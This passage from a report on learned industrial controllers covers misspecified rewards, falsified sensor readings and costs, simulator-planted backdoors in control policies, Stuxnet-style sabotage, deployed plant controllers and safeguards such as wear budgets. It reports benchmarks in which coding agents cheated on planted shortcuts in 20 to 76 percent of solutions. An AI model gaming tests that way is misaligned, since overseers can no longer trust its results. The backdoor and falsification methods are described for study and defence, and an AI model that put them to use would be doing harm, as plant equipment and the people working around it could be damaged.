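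The main measure of capability was the size of the controller's neural network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks often scored higher on the faulty objective and lower on the true one. In five of the nine cases, the faulty objective led to poor results on the true one, and in four of those, the score on the true objective dropped suddenly.

In one traffic simulation, a learned controller drove some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average journey, but the objective rewarded high average speed. Controllers with small neural networks let the cars merge, but those with larger networks stopped them on the ramp. This kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving quickly and left the cars on the ramp stuck. An engineer who had tested only the small networks would have had little warning of this behavior.

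The kind of fault in the objective also mattered. Only one of the four objectives that gave a concern too little weight led to poor results, while four of the five that omitted a concern, replaced it, or measured it in too small an area did. Leaving wear out may therefore be riskier than giving it too little weight, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

The cases most like wear gave mixed results. Penalizing lane changes too lightly caused a sudden failure as networks grew, but penalizing acceleration too lightly did not. In the Atari game, the true objective included smooth movement, and the faulty one gave it too little weight. Larger networks did no worse on the true objective. With longer training, scores on both objectives improved at first, but the true score then fell.

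Finer control could be harmful too. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic controller choose its acceleration more precisely, its score on the faulty objective stayed about the same, but its score on the intended one fell. Replacing a plant's on-off equipment with variable drives gives a controller the same kind of extra precision, although the drives can also reduce wear.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later confirmed part of this finding in the same traffic, pandemic and blood-sugar simulations. The faulty objectives rose and fell with the true ones in ordinary operation, yet controllers trained hard on them still exploited the difference. A controller could exploit a wear estimate based on a plant's usual loads in the same way.

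The evidence on capability is less consistent, and the newest tests concern coding agents rather than plant controllers. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how agents' programs perform on tests the agents can see and on hidden tests of the same requirements. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that the share of solutions that involved cheating ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the agents to produce valid solutions did not reliably reduce cheating.

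Pan and colleagues' simulations are probably a better guide to learned plant control than *SpecBench*, which seems to contradict them. The agents in *SpecBench* also had a written specification, and stronger models were better at working out what it was meant to achieve. A controller trained only on a reward has no such description of what its owner wants.

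## Experiments with learned controllers that have been tampered with

Researchers have tampered with learned controllers' measurements, the cost or reward signals they learn from, and the policies themselves, mostly in simulation. They usually measured overloaded power lines, vehicles in the wrong place or crashed robots, not wear. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of whether an adversary can steer a controller than of how much that would shorten equipment life.

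### False measurements

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Chen, Arnold and colleagues falsified the measurements that learned controllers received in two simulated power grids. One grid had six nodes and used made-up data on demand, sun and wind. The other was a standard 39-node test grid that used real data. The controllers set the output of generators and batteries, and lost points for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits.

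Chen and colleagues trained these controllers with two algorithms, PPO (also used in the heat pump experiment) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). They compared the controllers with model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method that calculates commands from a model of the system, here a simplified model of the grid.

The adversary in this study could see the grid's measurements, shift them by up to 5 percent, and try out inputs on the controller to learn how it responded, but it could not change the controller's program. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because grid operators often keep a secure copy of their control algorithm, while attackers have broken into sensor and communication networks before. They compared random measurement errors with errors of the same size that the adversary chose to distort the controller's commands. In the table of average scores, numbers closer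 to zero are better.

| Grid and controller | True measurements | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes, MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 nodes, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 nodes, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 nodes, MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 nodes, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 nodes, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Both learned controllers beat MPC on the small grid when the measurements were true, but they did far worse than MPC on both grids when the measurement errors were chosen deliberately. Under chosen errors, PPO's losses grew about 45-fold on the small grid and fivefold on the large one, while MPC's grew by 9 percent and 73 percent. The exact ratios mean little because the scores varied widely between tests, and PPO even did better with random errors than with true measurements on the large grid. But chosen errors did more harm than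 random ones in every row. A controller that copes with noisy sensors in testing may therefore still fail when someone chooses the errors.

In another test, the adversary tried to overload one line in the six-node grid. The false measurements led the PPO controller to charge a battery at one end of the line during peak demand. The line was overloaded for more than 8 of the 24 simulated hours. Charging a battery is a permitted command and might have been correct at another time of day.

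Chen and colleagues measured the overload but not any damage to the line. Too much current heats a line, and repeated heating can shorten its life. On a real grid, a protective relay might disconnect the line before it was damaged, though customers could then lose power.

They also tested a controller on a task from the Learning to Run a Power Network competition, in which it had to keep a grid going by switching lines and rearranging connections. Deliberately chosen errors in its measurements cut its average score from 202 to 42 and its average run from about 18 steps to 5. Because the controller lasted only about 18 steps even with true measurements, this result is weaker evidence about a controller good enough to install.

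The attack affected some pieces of equipment more than others. On the 39-node grid, it barely changed the controller's power commands to two of the generators. In the competition task, the controller's best few options had almost equal scores, so a small error was enough to change its choice. An owner might therefore learn more from testing each actuator separately than from a single score for the whole controller.

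Nobody knows whether a grid operator would have noticed the errors. Chen and colleagues kept them small so that they might pass the checks operators use to reject bad data, but did not run such a check. Those checks usually compare measurements with one another, since the power flowing into a node must equal the power flowing out. The study did not require the errors to agree with each other, so it does not show that an adversary could keep many false values consistent.

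### Who does the damage

In its pressure attack at Natanz, Stuxnet replayed recorded readings to deceive operators and the plant's main program, but it also cut off that program's commands and moved the valves itself. In the grid simulation, the adversary sent no commands to any equipment. It deceived the controller, whose own commands overloaded the line.

An adversary who works this way needs access only to the measurements, but can't cause harm beyond what the controller can command. If the controller in the six-node grid had been unable to charge the battery during peak hours, the adversary would have needed another way to overload the line.

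If Langner is right, the small pressure controllers at Natanz also caused harm themselves, by responding correctly to false readings. But the learned grid controllers seem to have been faulty, because a 5 percent error should rarely turn a good decision into a terrible one, and model predictive control (MPC) lost much less from errors of the same size.

One likely reason is that nothing built into the learned controllers kept line flow and voltage within limits. Training only penalized the controllers for exceeding those limits, which did not guarantee that they would respect them when their inputs changed slightly. Chen and colleagues note that their adversary can also represent the worst case of ordinary measurement error. The same weakness could therefore cause harm without an attacker, though the results for random errors suggest this would happen less often.

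Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned of this kind of attack in an earlier brief on machine learning and industrial cyberattacks. It said attackers could train a model on a plant's network data and use it to generate false sensor readings, which would make the system adjust itself in ways that damage the equipment or the product. The warning applied to industrial control in general, not just learned controllers.

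CSET also expected attackers to use machine learning to model an industrial process before attacking it, so that fewer attacks would fail. It thought this would help only attackers who were already skilled. A model learned from plant data might replace some of the plant research that Stuxnet required. CSET therefore singled out the data historian, the computer that stores a plant's past measurements, as something attackers would want.

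### Falsified costs

An adversary who reaches the training data can do harm without being present when the controller runs. Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, asked how far someone would have to falsify the costs that a controller learns from. They chose a type of problem simple enough to analyze exactly. The next state of the system depends linearly on its present state *x* and the command *u*, apart from random noise, and the cost at each step is quadratic:

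next state = Ax + Bu + noise

cost = x′Dx + d′x + r + u′Eu

Here *A* and *B* describe the system. *D* sets the charge for being away from the target, *E* sets the charge for effort, *d* can shift the point where the cost is lowest, and *r* is a constant. The best policy for such a problem is also linear:

u = Kx + k

*K* determines how strongly the controller responds to a deviation, and *k* is a constant push that determines where the system comes to rest.

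Huang and Zhu proved that a small enough change in the cost coefficients changes the optimal policy by at most a proportional amount, so a controller of this type has some protection against small errors in its costs. They also showed that an adversary can't induce every policy by changing the costs, because some policies aren't optimal under any valid set of costs.

In another simulation, a controller was supposed to bring a vehicle moving in three dimensions to rest at the origin. The controller learned from a record of 400 steps. The adversary knew only that record and could change only the costs in it. Changing the cost data by 2.296 percent, measured over the whole record, was enough to produce a policy that took the vehicle to a dangerous position and kept it there.

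The falsified data changed only the constant *k* and left *K* the same to four decimal places. A tank controller altered in the same way would correct the water level as quickly as before but hold it at the wrong height. Engineers who tested only the speed and smoothness of its response would miss the fault, but anyone who compared the final level with the intended one would see it immediately.

The figure of 2.296 percent depends on what one measures, and it does not mean that smaller falsifications are safe or that larger ones are necessary. For the same vehicle and nearly the same bad policy, Huang and Zhu calculated the smallest change needed in the cost coefficients. It came to 1.81, more than half the total size of the true coefficients, which is about 3.3 on the same measure. A falsification that is hard to see in individual records can therefore still be obvious to an engineer who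 works out which cost formula would produce those records.

Another version of the experiment used a controller that kept learning while it ran. The adversary, who this time knew the system's equations, falsified each cost before it reached the controller. After about 22 updates, the policy had settled close to the one the adversary wanted. The false costs were close to the true ones when the vehicle was almost at rest, and further off when it was far from the target or moving fast. Huang and Zhu tested no detector in either version, although they made the false costs consistent with the recorded states and commands to make them harder to spot.

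The vehicle does not wear out in this simulation, so the link to equipment life is indirect. The earlier turbine example shows the link more clearly. Each crossing of the rough zone earned $30 and the objective charged $100 for wear, so an adversary would have to cut the recorded charge by more than 70 percent before ordinary crossings became worthwhile. If the owner had set the charge at $31, a cut of 4 percent would be enough. The size of the cut needed therefore depends on how far the original charge exceeds the earnings from a crossing.

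The turbine example also shows why the proportional limit may provide little reassurance in a real plant. A linear policy shifts gradually as its costs change, but a controller that decides whether to cross the rough zone may go from no crossings a day to 40 as soon as the charge falls below $30.

An adversary may find it harder to tamper with cost signals in a plant than in Huang and Zhu's examples, which include user ratings and costs sent over a network. Many plant controllers calculate their own cost signals from measurements, using a formula that an engineer wrote, so an adversary would have to change the formula, the training records or the measurements.

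### Backdoored policies

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a policy. The controller behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its observations, and then does what the attacker chose. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending against backdoors, defines one with two conditions, where *x* is an ordinary observation and *x\** is the same observation with the trigger added:

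backdoored policy(x) ≈ clean policy(x)

backdoored policy(x\*) ≈ attacker's policy(x\*)

The trigger can be a single state, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, or a sequence of several steps. Stuxnet's pressure attack used a sequential trigger, since its conditions covered days of operation.

Two well-known attacks, TrojDRL (2019) and SleeperNets (2024), plant a backdoor by altering observations and rewards during training. Both require a lot of access, and SleeperNets, for example, may need malware on the training computer.

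Later papers cover other points of attack. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) adds a backdoor to a policy after it has been trained. *PNAct* (2025) considers an owner who pays another company to train the controller, or downloads a trained policy, and receives one with a backdoor. In either case, a plant could install a backdoored policy even if its own training computers were secure.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, studied an adversary who publishes a simulator for others to train in. The adversary never sees the user's rewards, which the user often calculates outside the simulator. The tampered simulator changed superficial details of some observations and how it carried out some of the controller's actions, but not the simulated physics.

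Rathbun and colleagues proved that, if acting at random is never the best way to do the task, an optimal policy in the tampered simulator always takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears and is otherwise optimal for the user's real task. Better training would therefore tend to make the backdoor more reliable rather than remove it, because the policy would get closer to the optimum.

Tests of the attack covered three simulated bodies (a running robot, a hopping robot and a reaching arm), two tasks for wheeled robots and four Atari games. The trigger appeared in 1 percent of training steps for the simulated bodies and 0.3 percent for the games. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's action, or one very close to it, in simulation.

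| Task | Tampered simulator | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Hopping robot | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% |
| Reaching arm | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Robot at an intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| Robot waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% |
| Atari games | 97.6–99.9% | 88.2–98.6% | 100% |

The older attacks worked well in the games, where a controller picks from a short list of actions, but were much less reliable with the robots, whose commands vary continuously. Rathbun and colleagues adapted both attacks to continuous commands themselves, so other adaptations might do better. The heating network that chooses among 81 combinations of settings is closer to an Atari game in this respect, while a controller that positions a valve is closer to the robots.

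To judge whether an owner would notice the tampering, Rathbun and colleagues measured how well the backdoored controllers did their ordinary task. The running robot scored 1,628 on average, against 1,736 for a clean one, and the waiter scored 393 against 441. The hopping robot scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. Most of these differences were about as large as the variation between training runs. In experiments on the simulated industrial process, Gu also found large differences between runs of the same procedure. An owner would therefore have little reason to take a slightly low score as a sign of tampering.

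SleeperNets was easier to spot in one case, the intersection. It produced the attacker's action there almost every time, but the controller's ordinary score fell from 238 to 159. Rathbun and colleagues did not test any detector against their attack. They argue that existing defenses would struggle because they need clean training data for comparison, which someone who trained in a tampered simulator does not have.

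### From simulation to real robots

Rathbun and colleagues also installed the backdoored policies on two real robots with depth cameras. A small wheeled robot normally crossed an intersection and avoided another robot, but with the trigger in view it accelerated, hardly turned and crashed. A larger robot, the waiter, normally delivered a ball to a table, but the trigger made it turn sharply, crash and drop the ball. The success rates of 92 and 93 percent for these tasks come from simulation. The evidence from the real robots is recorded demonstrations, which show that the behavior can carry over from simulation but not how reliably.

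*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which appeared a month earlier, also set off a backdoor in a real robot, using a printable trigger. It points out that outside a simulator an attacker can usually alter only some of what the robot observes. For example, a printed pattern changes the camera image but not the robot's other readings. An attacker might face the same difficulty with a plant controller that has dozens of sensors, if the trigger depended on several of them at once.

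Rathbun and colleagues require triggers that never occur in normal operation, which keeps the backdoor from going off during tests. Someone therefore has to make the trigger appear once the controller is at work, perhaps by altering a reading or placing an object in front of a camera. This is an important difference from Stuxnet, whose triggers were conditions that the plant would reach by itself, so nobody had to send a signal.

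*BehaviorGuard*'s definition of a backdoor allows particular system states as triggers, so an attacker might choose a rare but natural combination of load and temperature. The backdoor would then activate without further action by the attacker, but engineers might set it off by accident if their tests included that combination.

These robot experiments show sudden harm, where one wrong movement is enough to cause a crash, whereas fatigue usually requires many repetitions. To wear out a turbine, a backdoor would have to make the controller cross the rough zone repeatedly, either because the trigger kept returning or because it switched the policy into a lasting mode. Neither study measured this kind of repeated stress or used an industrial plant. They support the idea that a learned policy can hide a timed response, but they provide little evidence about slow damage.

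### Corrupted engineering simulations

In April 2026, SentinelOne disclosed fast16, the 2005 malware that altered engineering calculations. Symantec's later analysis, *Fast16*, identified the commercial simulation programs LS-DYNA and AUTODYN among the malware's targets. Engineers use both for many purposes, including vehicle crash tests, but fast16 acted only on certain simulations related to nuclear weapons, where it reduced some of the calculated values.

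Like Stuxnet, Fast16 waited for particular conditions and required close knowledge of its target. According to SecurityWeek, it also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who checked a suspicious calculation by repeating it on another machine could get the same wrong answer.

It is unclear whether the engineers noticed the changes. Symantec thinks an expert might have seen that some results were inconsistent, because the malware changed only some of the values. It also found that the attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after supporting a newer one. The engineers may have seen something odd and gone back to the old version, but Symantec treats this as anecdotal evidence.

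Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, written soon after the disclosure, suggested that the malware might make a material look stronger than it was, so that a real part would fail early. Symantec's findings have since superseded that guess about the target. But in other engineering work, a machine can still fail because its designer relied on false calculations, even if no malware reaches the plant.

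Fast16 did not involve learned controllers, so the idea that a corrupted simulator could mistrain one is an inference from two separate pieces of evidence. Rathbun and colleagues showed that someone who controls a simulator can control part of what a policy learns, but they changed how the simulator carried out actions, not its physics. In the battery-charging experiment, the controller kept raising the current when the simulation left out aging. An intruder who secretly removed the aging model would probably have produced much the same policy.

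Checks against the real plant would catch some corrupted simulators. For example, Lademann and colleagues' calibration of the heating network would probably have exposed tampering with the simulated gas consumption. It would have missed a change to only the estimated wear per start, because wear does not appear in the gas or electricity totals and cannot be measured quickly at the plant. Wear may therefore be one of the easier parts of a simulator to falsify unnoticed, though no experiment has tested this.

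### Attackers that use AI

In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested a learned attacker against a controller that was not learned, on a liquid-mixing testbed meant to represent plants such as waterworks. They found that the attacker could increase wear on actuators while detectors missed much of what it did.

Other reports from 2026 cover how attackers get access to industrial equipment rather than the damage they do. In August, NSA (2026) and other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI) describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

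## How much authority deployed learned controllers hold

Stuxnet's code fully controlled the outputs of the PLCs it took over. If learned controllers held even wider authority, an intruder or a poor objective could do more harm through them. The comparison depends on how many actuators or setpoints a controller can change, how far and how fast it can move each one, and whether a person has to approve each command.

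Each measure guards against a different kind of damage. On the water tank, a limit on how often the pump may start prevents wear from rapid cycling, but the pump could still run for weeks at a flow that strains its bearings unless a separate limit restricts its range of flows. Human approval helps only if the person can recognize a harmful command, and a single pump start looks harmless even when it is part of rapid cycling.

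Stuxnet had wide authority in four respects. It could reach 164 or more centrifuges through a single PLC, raise the drives' maximum speed, follow its own schedule and act without anyone's approval.

### Controllers that move valves directly

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller runs part of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article sponsored by the automation company Yokogawa, describes a talk on the project by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant.

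The plant removed human approval in stages. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples*, published in March 2021 by Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the system as one that only advised operators. Before the controller took over, operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the two valves by itself for 35 days in early 2022. The controller at Yokkaichi sets the valve openings directly, whereas Yokogawa's other products enter or suggest setpoints for conventional loops (Yokogawa, 2022).

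ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in 2023. According to Sakura, it has run for more than four years "without model-related problems". Rule-based limits restrict its commands, the older alarms and interlocks (devices that block an action under unsafe conditions) remain active, and operators can switch it off.

During the 35-day test, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the controller. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says they were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They let it continue, and by Sakura's account nobody had to take over. Such a controller is hard to supervise because an unfamiliar valve movement may be an improvement or the start of operation that damages equipment.

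According to the published results, steam use fell by 40 percent and the controller keeps the liquid level within 5 percent of its target. The results do not include how far the valves travel or how often they need repair. The plant's staff would like to hold the level within 2 percent, which might require more valve movement, just as tighter control of the tank meant more pump starts. A better policy might instead achieve it with fewer corrections.

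The four years may also cover more than one policy. Yokogawa (2023) says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but the company later said a new version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns.

ENEOS Corporation, a refiner in the same group, gives learned controllers more valves. It developed them with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, for its refinery in Kawasaki. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023), the first has run a butadiene unit since January 2023 and adjusts nine valves at once. A larger one followed in January 2024 on a unit that distills crude oil. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that it monitors 930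 sensors and adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS's undated web page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both as in regular operation. In February 2026, ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* still presented the crude unit as a landmark but gave no details of its performance.

The Liaison Council's 2021 summary describes the Kawasaki design before it entered regular use. A model learns from past data to predict product properties and flows, and the system sends the operating values it calculates straight to the plant. The summary sets several requirements:

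- The output must stay within the range allowed for safe operation, and the equipment must stay within its design limits.
- The system must indicate when the plant has moved outside the conditions it was trained on.
- Alarms caused by disturbances should fall as close to zero as possible.
- Production and energy efficiency, converted into money, should stay above a certain level.

None of these requirements covers wear within the design limits. The alarm target would be risky if the controller could change the alarm thresholds, but the controller is described as outputting only operating values.

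The newest case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated learned controllers were directly running the plant's acid gas removal, which cleans natural gas with a solvent called amine. Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to keep that system's safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, and operators intervened much less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

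The announcement does not give the number of valves, their permitted range or any rate limit, so we cannot tell how much authority the controllers hold. It also gives no wear data. If the controllers save amine by circulating less of it, each liter carries more acid gas, which can make steel corrode faster. Corrosion measurements would show whether this is happening.

### Controllers that send setpoints

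In cooling systems, conventional controllers usually do more of the work. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a learned controller on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. The learned controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months and used 9 percent less energy than the existing program at the university and 13 percent less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

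Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and compared up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, after allowing for uncertainty. The settings included water temperatures, pump flow and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers in use. The plant's rule-based program received the chosen settings and operated the equipment.

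The reward was the negative of energy use, so it did not penalize wear. Luo and colleagues instead protected the chillers by preventing them from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The model looked only 15 minutes ahead and could not plan for that limit, so they used handwritten rules to choose how many chillers to run. They also kept the controller from changing the order in which chillers start, because the plant had to balance the chillers' running time over several weeks. The learned model therefore did not control two of the decisions most closely tied to wear.

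The controller still had considerable authority. At one site, it could set the chillers' water temperature from 40 to 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) and the flow of cooling water from 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute. Each change had a minimum and a maximum size. About 5 percent of the time, the controller deliberately tried a promising action whose effect it could not predict well. This amounted to about 14 trials a day on working equipment, all of which had to stay within the same limits.

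The controller was subject to 59 limits on the settings, which it could always obey, and 24 on later measurements, which it could obey only if its predictions were right. It broke the measurement limits about as often as the old program did. Luo and colleagues explain that some of these limits were too tight for either to satisfy.

A building operator had to flip a switch before the controller could act. If the controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the old program took over, and someone had to flip the switch again. Luo and colleagues say this automatic handover sometimes alerted them to faulty data, but they do not report how often it happened.

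The trials built on Google's system for cooling data centers. It began in 2016 by making recommendations to operators, and by 2018 it was carrying out its own decisions every five minutes. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that engineers confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. The local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and operators could return to the older rules at any time.

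Gamble and Gao don't give the number of settings or any wear data. Their account covers only the system's first months, so it can't show how Google cools its data centers in 2026. The economics survey also doesn't classify the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, but the system would have the same authority however it learned.

In oil refining, learned controllers often sit above existing control software. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describes reinforcement-learning controllers from the vendor Imubit that issue new setpoints every few minutes. Another Imubit page, *Deep Learning Process control*, says operators can tighten the controllers' limits at any time. Some of these controllers account for slow deterioration. Tan describes one that gives up some immediate output to make a catalyst last longer, and another that limits fouling in furnaces. Catalyst decline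 and fouling both eventually reduce output, so their cost is easier to estimate than that of a crack in a bolt.

The number of settings a controller adjusts is a poor guide to its reach, as two systems from another vendor show. In *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, Linares and Spinner describe one that adjusts 10 variables every minute across four distillation columns and had run for more than two years without needing approval for each move. The other adjusts only two temperature targets, every five minutes, and existing controllers carry them out. But those targets determine how the feed divides among three downstream units, so a poor choice could affect all three.

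Engineers set a maximum step size for these systems after consulting the refinery's control staff. Authorized users can also change the prices in the objective or switch off some of its terms. An intruder with the same permissions could redirect the controller without altering its model, much as Huang and Zhu's adversary did by falsifying costs.

### Less power over each device

The deployed controllers with enough published detail compare with Stuxnet as follows.

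| Controller | What it can change | Range | Timing | Approval of each command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, speed attack | 164 drives per PLC | Up to a maximum it could rewrite | Its own schedule | None |
| Yokkaichi column | 2 valves | Rule-based limits, values unpublished | Unpublished | None since 2022 |
| Kawasaki crude unit | 13 valves | Range allowed for safe operation, values unpublished | Unpublished | None |
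| Chiller plants | 12 settings, some chosen by handwritten rules | Published for one site | Every 5 minutes, with limits on step size and chiller switching | None, once switched on |
| Refinery columns | 10 variables | Limits set by operators | Every minute, with a maximum step | None |

By these figures, none of the learned controllers has wider authority than the PLCs that Stuxnet took over. They adjust far fewer devices, and people have deliberately restricted how they do so. Their only similarity to Stuxnet is that they act without approval for each command.

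A count of devices exaggerates the difference. Natanz had thousands of small, identical machines. A single valve on a crude oil unit may carry a large share of a refinery's flow, so thirteen such valves could matter more than 164 centrifuge drives.

Some learned controllers have no more authority than the systems they replace. The controller in the chiller plants adjusted settings that the old program already controlled. The change was greater at Kawasaki and Yokkaichi, where one policy now moves several valves at once that operators used to adjust by hand. A staff member at Yokkaichi said a person could not operate even two valves at the same time.

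How much authority an intruder would gain depends on where the limits are enforced. A step limit inside the optimizer restrains a misspecified controller, but someone who takes over the optimizer might remove it, just as Stuxnet raised the maximum speed at Natanz. The second check in Google's local control system would still work if an intruder took over only the cloud software. The building management systems in the chiller trials also had their own safety checks and could modify a command before passing it on. The published accounts of the Yokkaichi controller do not specify which computer enforces its rule-based limits.

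### Acceptable settings that combine badly

Limits on individual settings can still allow a harmful combination. *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025) describes an example at the Big West Oil refinery in Utah. Legrande works for the refinery, and McCloud works for Imubit, which supplied the refinery's learned controller. One of the refinery's distillation columns was too small for its job. Operators wanted to maximize both the heat at the bottom, which sends vapor up the column, and the liquid returning at the top.

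Each choice made sense for the product it was meant to improve, but together they kept the column near or beyond the point of flooding, where rising vapor stops liquid from draining and the products no longer separate properly. According to the article in the refining magazine PTQ (2025), operators often had to adjust the column after it flooded and then spend more time getting the products back to specification. This was a process upset, and the article does not report any damage to the column.

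A simple model shows why separate limits fail here. Let *x* be the heat and *y* the returning liquid, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the column floods when

x + y > 1.5

Any value of *x* or *y* is acceptable if the other setting is chosen to suit it, but one-eighth of all combinations flood the column. An optimizer whose score rises with either setting will choose x = y = 1, the worst combination. Capping both settings at 0.75 would prevent flooding but would also rule out about 36 percent of the safe combinations. A joint limit on x + y avoids that loss, but whoever sets it has to know that the two settings interact.

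Adding settings quickly makes it impossible to test every combination. Two valves with three positions each have 9 combinations, and 13 such valves have about 1.6 million. Luo and colleagues estimated that even a coarse list of settings for their chiller plant would contain about 10 million combinations before they applied the limits. Building managers could recognize a bad situation, but had never needed to list every one in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, leaving no permitted action.

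Coordination can also prevent these problems. At Big West, the learned controller adjusted both settings together, reduced the flooding and raised the column's throughput by 2 percent. Flooding quickly reduces output, so the controller had feedback that favored avoiding it. A combination of settings that slowly fatigues a part provides no such feedback. In Åstrand and colleagues' simulated wind farm, for example, controllers rewarded only for power allowed extra fatigue on the second turbine.

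Stuxnet's pressure attack combined valve closures that were each routine, but its developers had to work out the combination. An optimizer with authority over many valves routinely searches through combinations, so it could find a harmful one even when each valve has tight limits.

### No reported damage

No account of these deployments reports equipment damage caused by a learned controller, but most accounts come from vendors or their customers, who have more reason to publicize savings than damage. According to the PTQ article, Imubit's technology has more than 90 applications in refining, but readers cannot tell from that total how many ran continuously or how many customers switched off. Luo and colleagues are more open about faults, but their trials were short.

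The operating record is also too short to rule out fairly frequent damage, even if none has occurred. Yokkaichi has about four years of operation, the Kawasaki crude unit had about two by February 2026 if it ran throughout, and the older of the refinery column systems has at least two, for a total of about eight. If damage occurred at random, on average once every ten years of operation, there would be a 45 percent chance of seeing none in eight years. At an average of once every 2.7 years, the chance would still be about 5 percent.

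A clean record is even less informative when wear is slow, because the risk of failure rises with age. If a controller shortened a valve's life from 20 years to 8, the valve could still run for the first four years without a fault. Comparing records of valve travel, starts, vibration and repairs from before and after the controller took over could reveal the change much sooner. The published accounts give energy savings to the nearest few percent, but none includes this comparison.

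## Safeguards and what each can detect or prevent

Most plant safeguards are meant either to keep a process within its operating limits or to detect an intruder. A misspecified controller can wear out a machine within those limits and without an intruder. Whether a safeguard helps therefore depends on what it measures and whether anyone can falsify those measurements.

### Hard limits on range and rate

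A range limit replaces any command outside a set interval with the nearest permitted value, and a rate limit restricts how far a command can move in one step. For a command *u*:

lowest ≤ u ≤ highest

|u now − u before| ≤ largest step

Both limits are cheap and easy to check. They work the same way whether a bad command comes from a poor objective, an intruder or a broken sensor, provided the controller can't rewrite them. Stuxnet rewrote such limits in its speed attack. A maximum fixed in hardware at 1,100 hertz would have blocked its command to speed up the rotors, but not its command a month later to slow them down. The plant could not have set a fixed minimum speed, because every rotor must pass through low speeds when it starts and stops.

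Each valve closure in the pressure attack was routine, so only a limit on how many centrifuges could be isolated together would have helped. A limit of ten per cascade, for example, would have prohibited closing the valves on 110. But the natural place to enforce such a limit was the PLC that Stuxnet had taken over.

A rate limit meant to protect a machine can increase wear by keeping it longer in a range where it shakes. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, a unit could cross this rough zone in about 10 seconds. With a limit of 1 megawatt per second, the crossing would have taken about five minutes.

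### Wear budgets

A wear budget limits how much of a part's life a controller may use in a given period. In the earlier turbine example, a part survives 20,000 crossings of the rough zone. If the owner wants it to last 20 years, the budget is

20,000 / (20 × 365) ≈ 2.7 crossings a day

An optimizer that crosses 40 times a day exceeds this budget on its third crossing of the first day, even though every command is permitted. Without a budget, the first sign of trouble might be a broken part 500 days later.

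A strict daily allowance would cause false alarms on busy days, so the owner might let unused crossings accumulate, up to a limit of, say, 30 days' worth, or about 82 crossings. A controller that began with the full 82 and crossed 40 times a day would use them up on the third day, when less than half a percent of the part's life had been used.

Limits on the machine's current state can't do this. They test quantities such as output, pressure or vibration at one moment, and the fortieth crossing takes the turbine through the same outputs as the first. A test of output that passes one will pass the other. To tell them apart, engineers have to treat damage as part of the machine's state and update it at every step:

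D next = D now + damage done in this step

In the example, each crossing adds 1/20,000 to *D*. The owner can then limit accumulated wear like any other quantity, by requiring *D* to stay below the share of the planned life that has passed, such as 0.05 after one year of a 20-year life.

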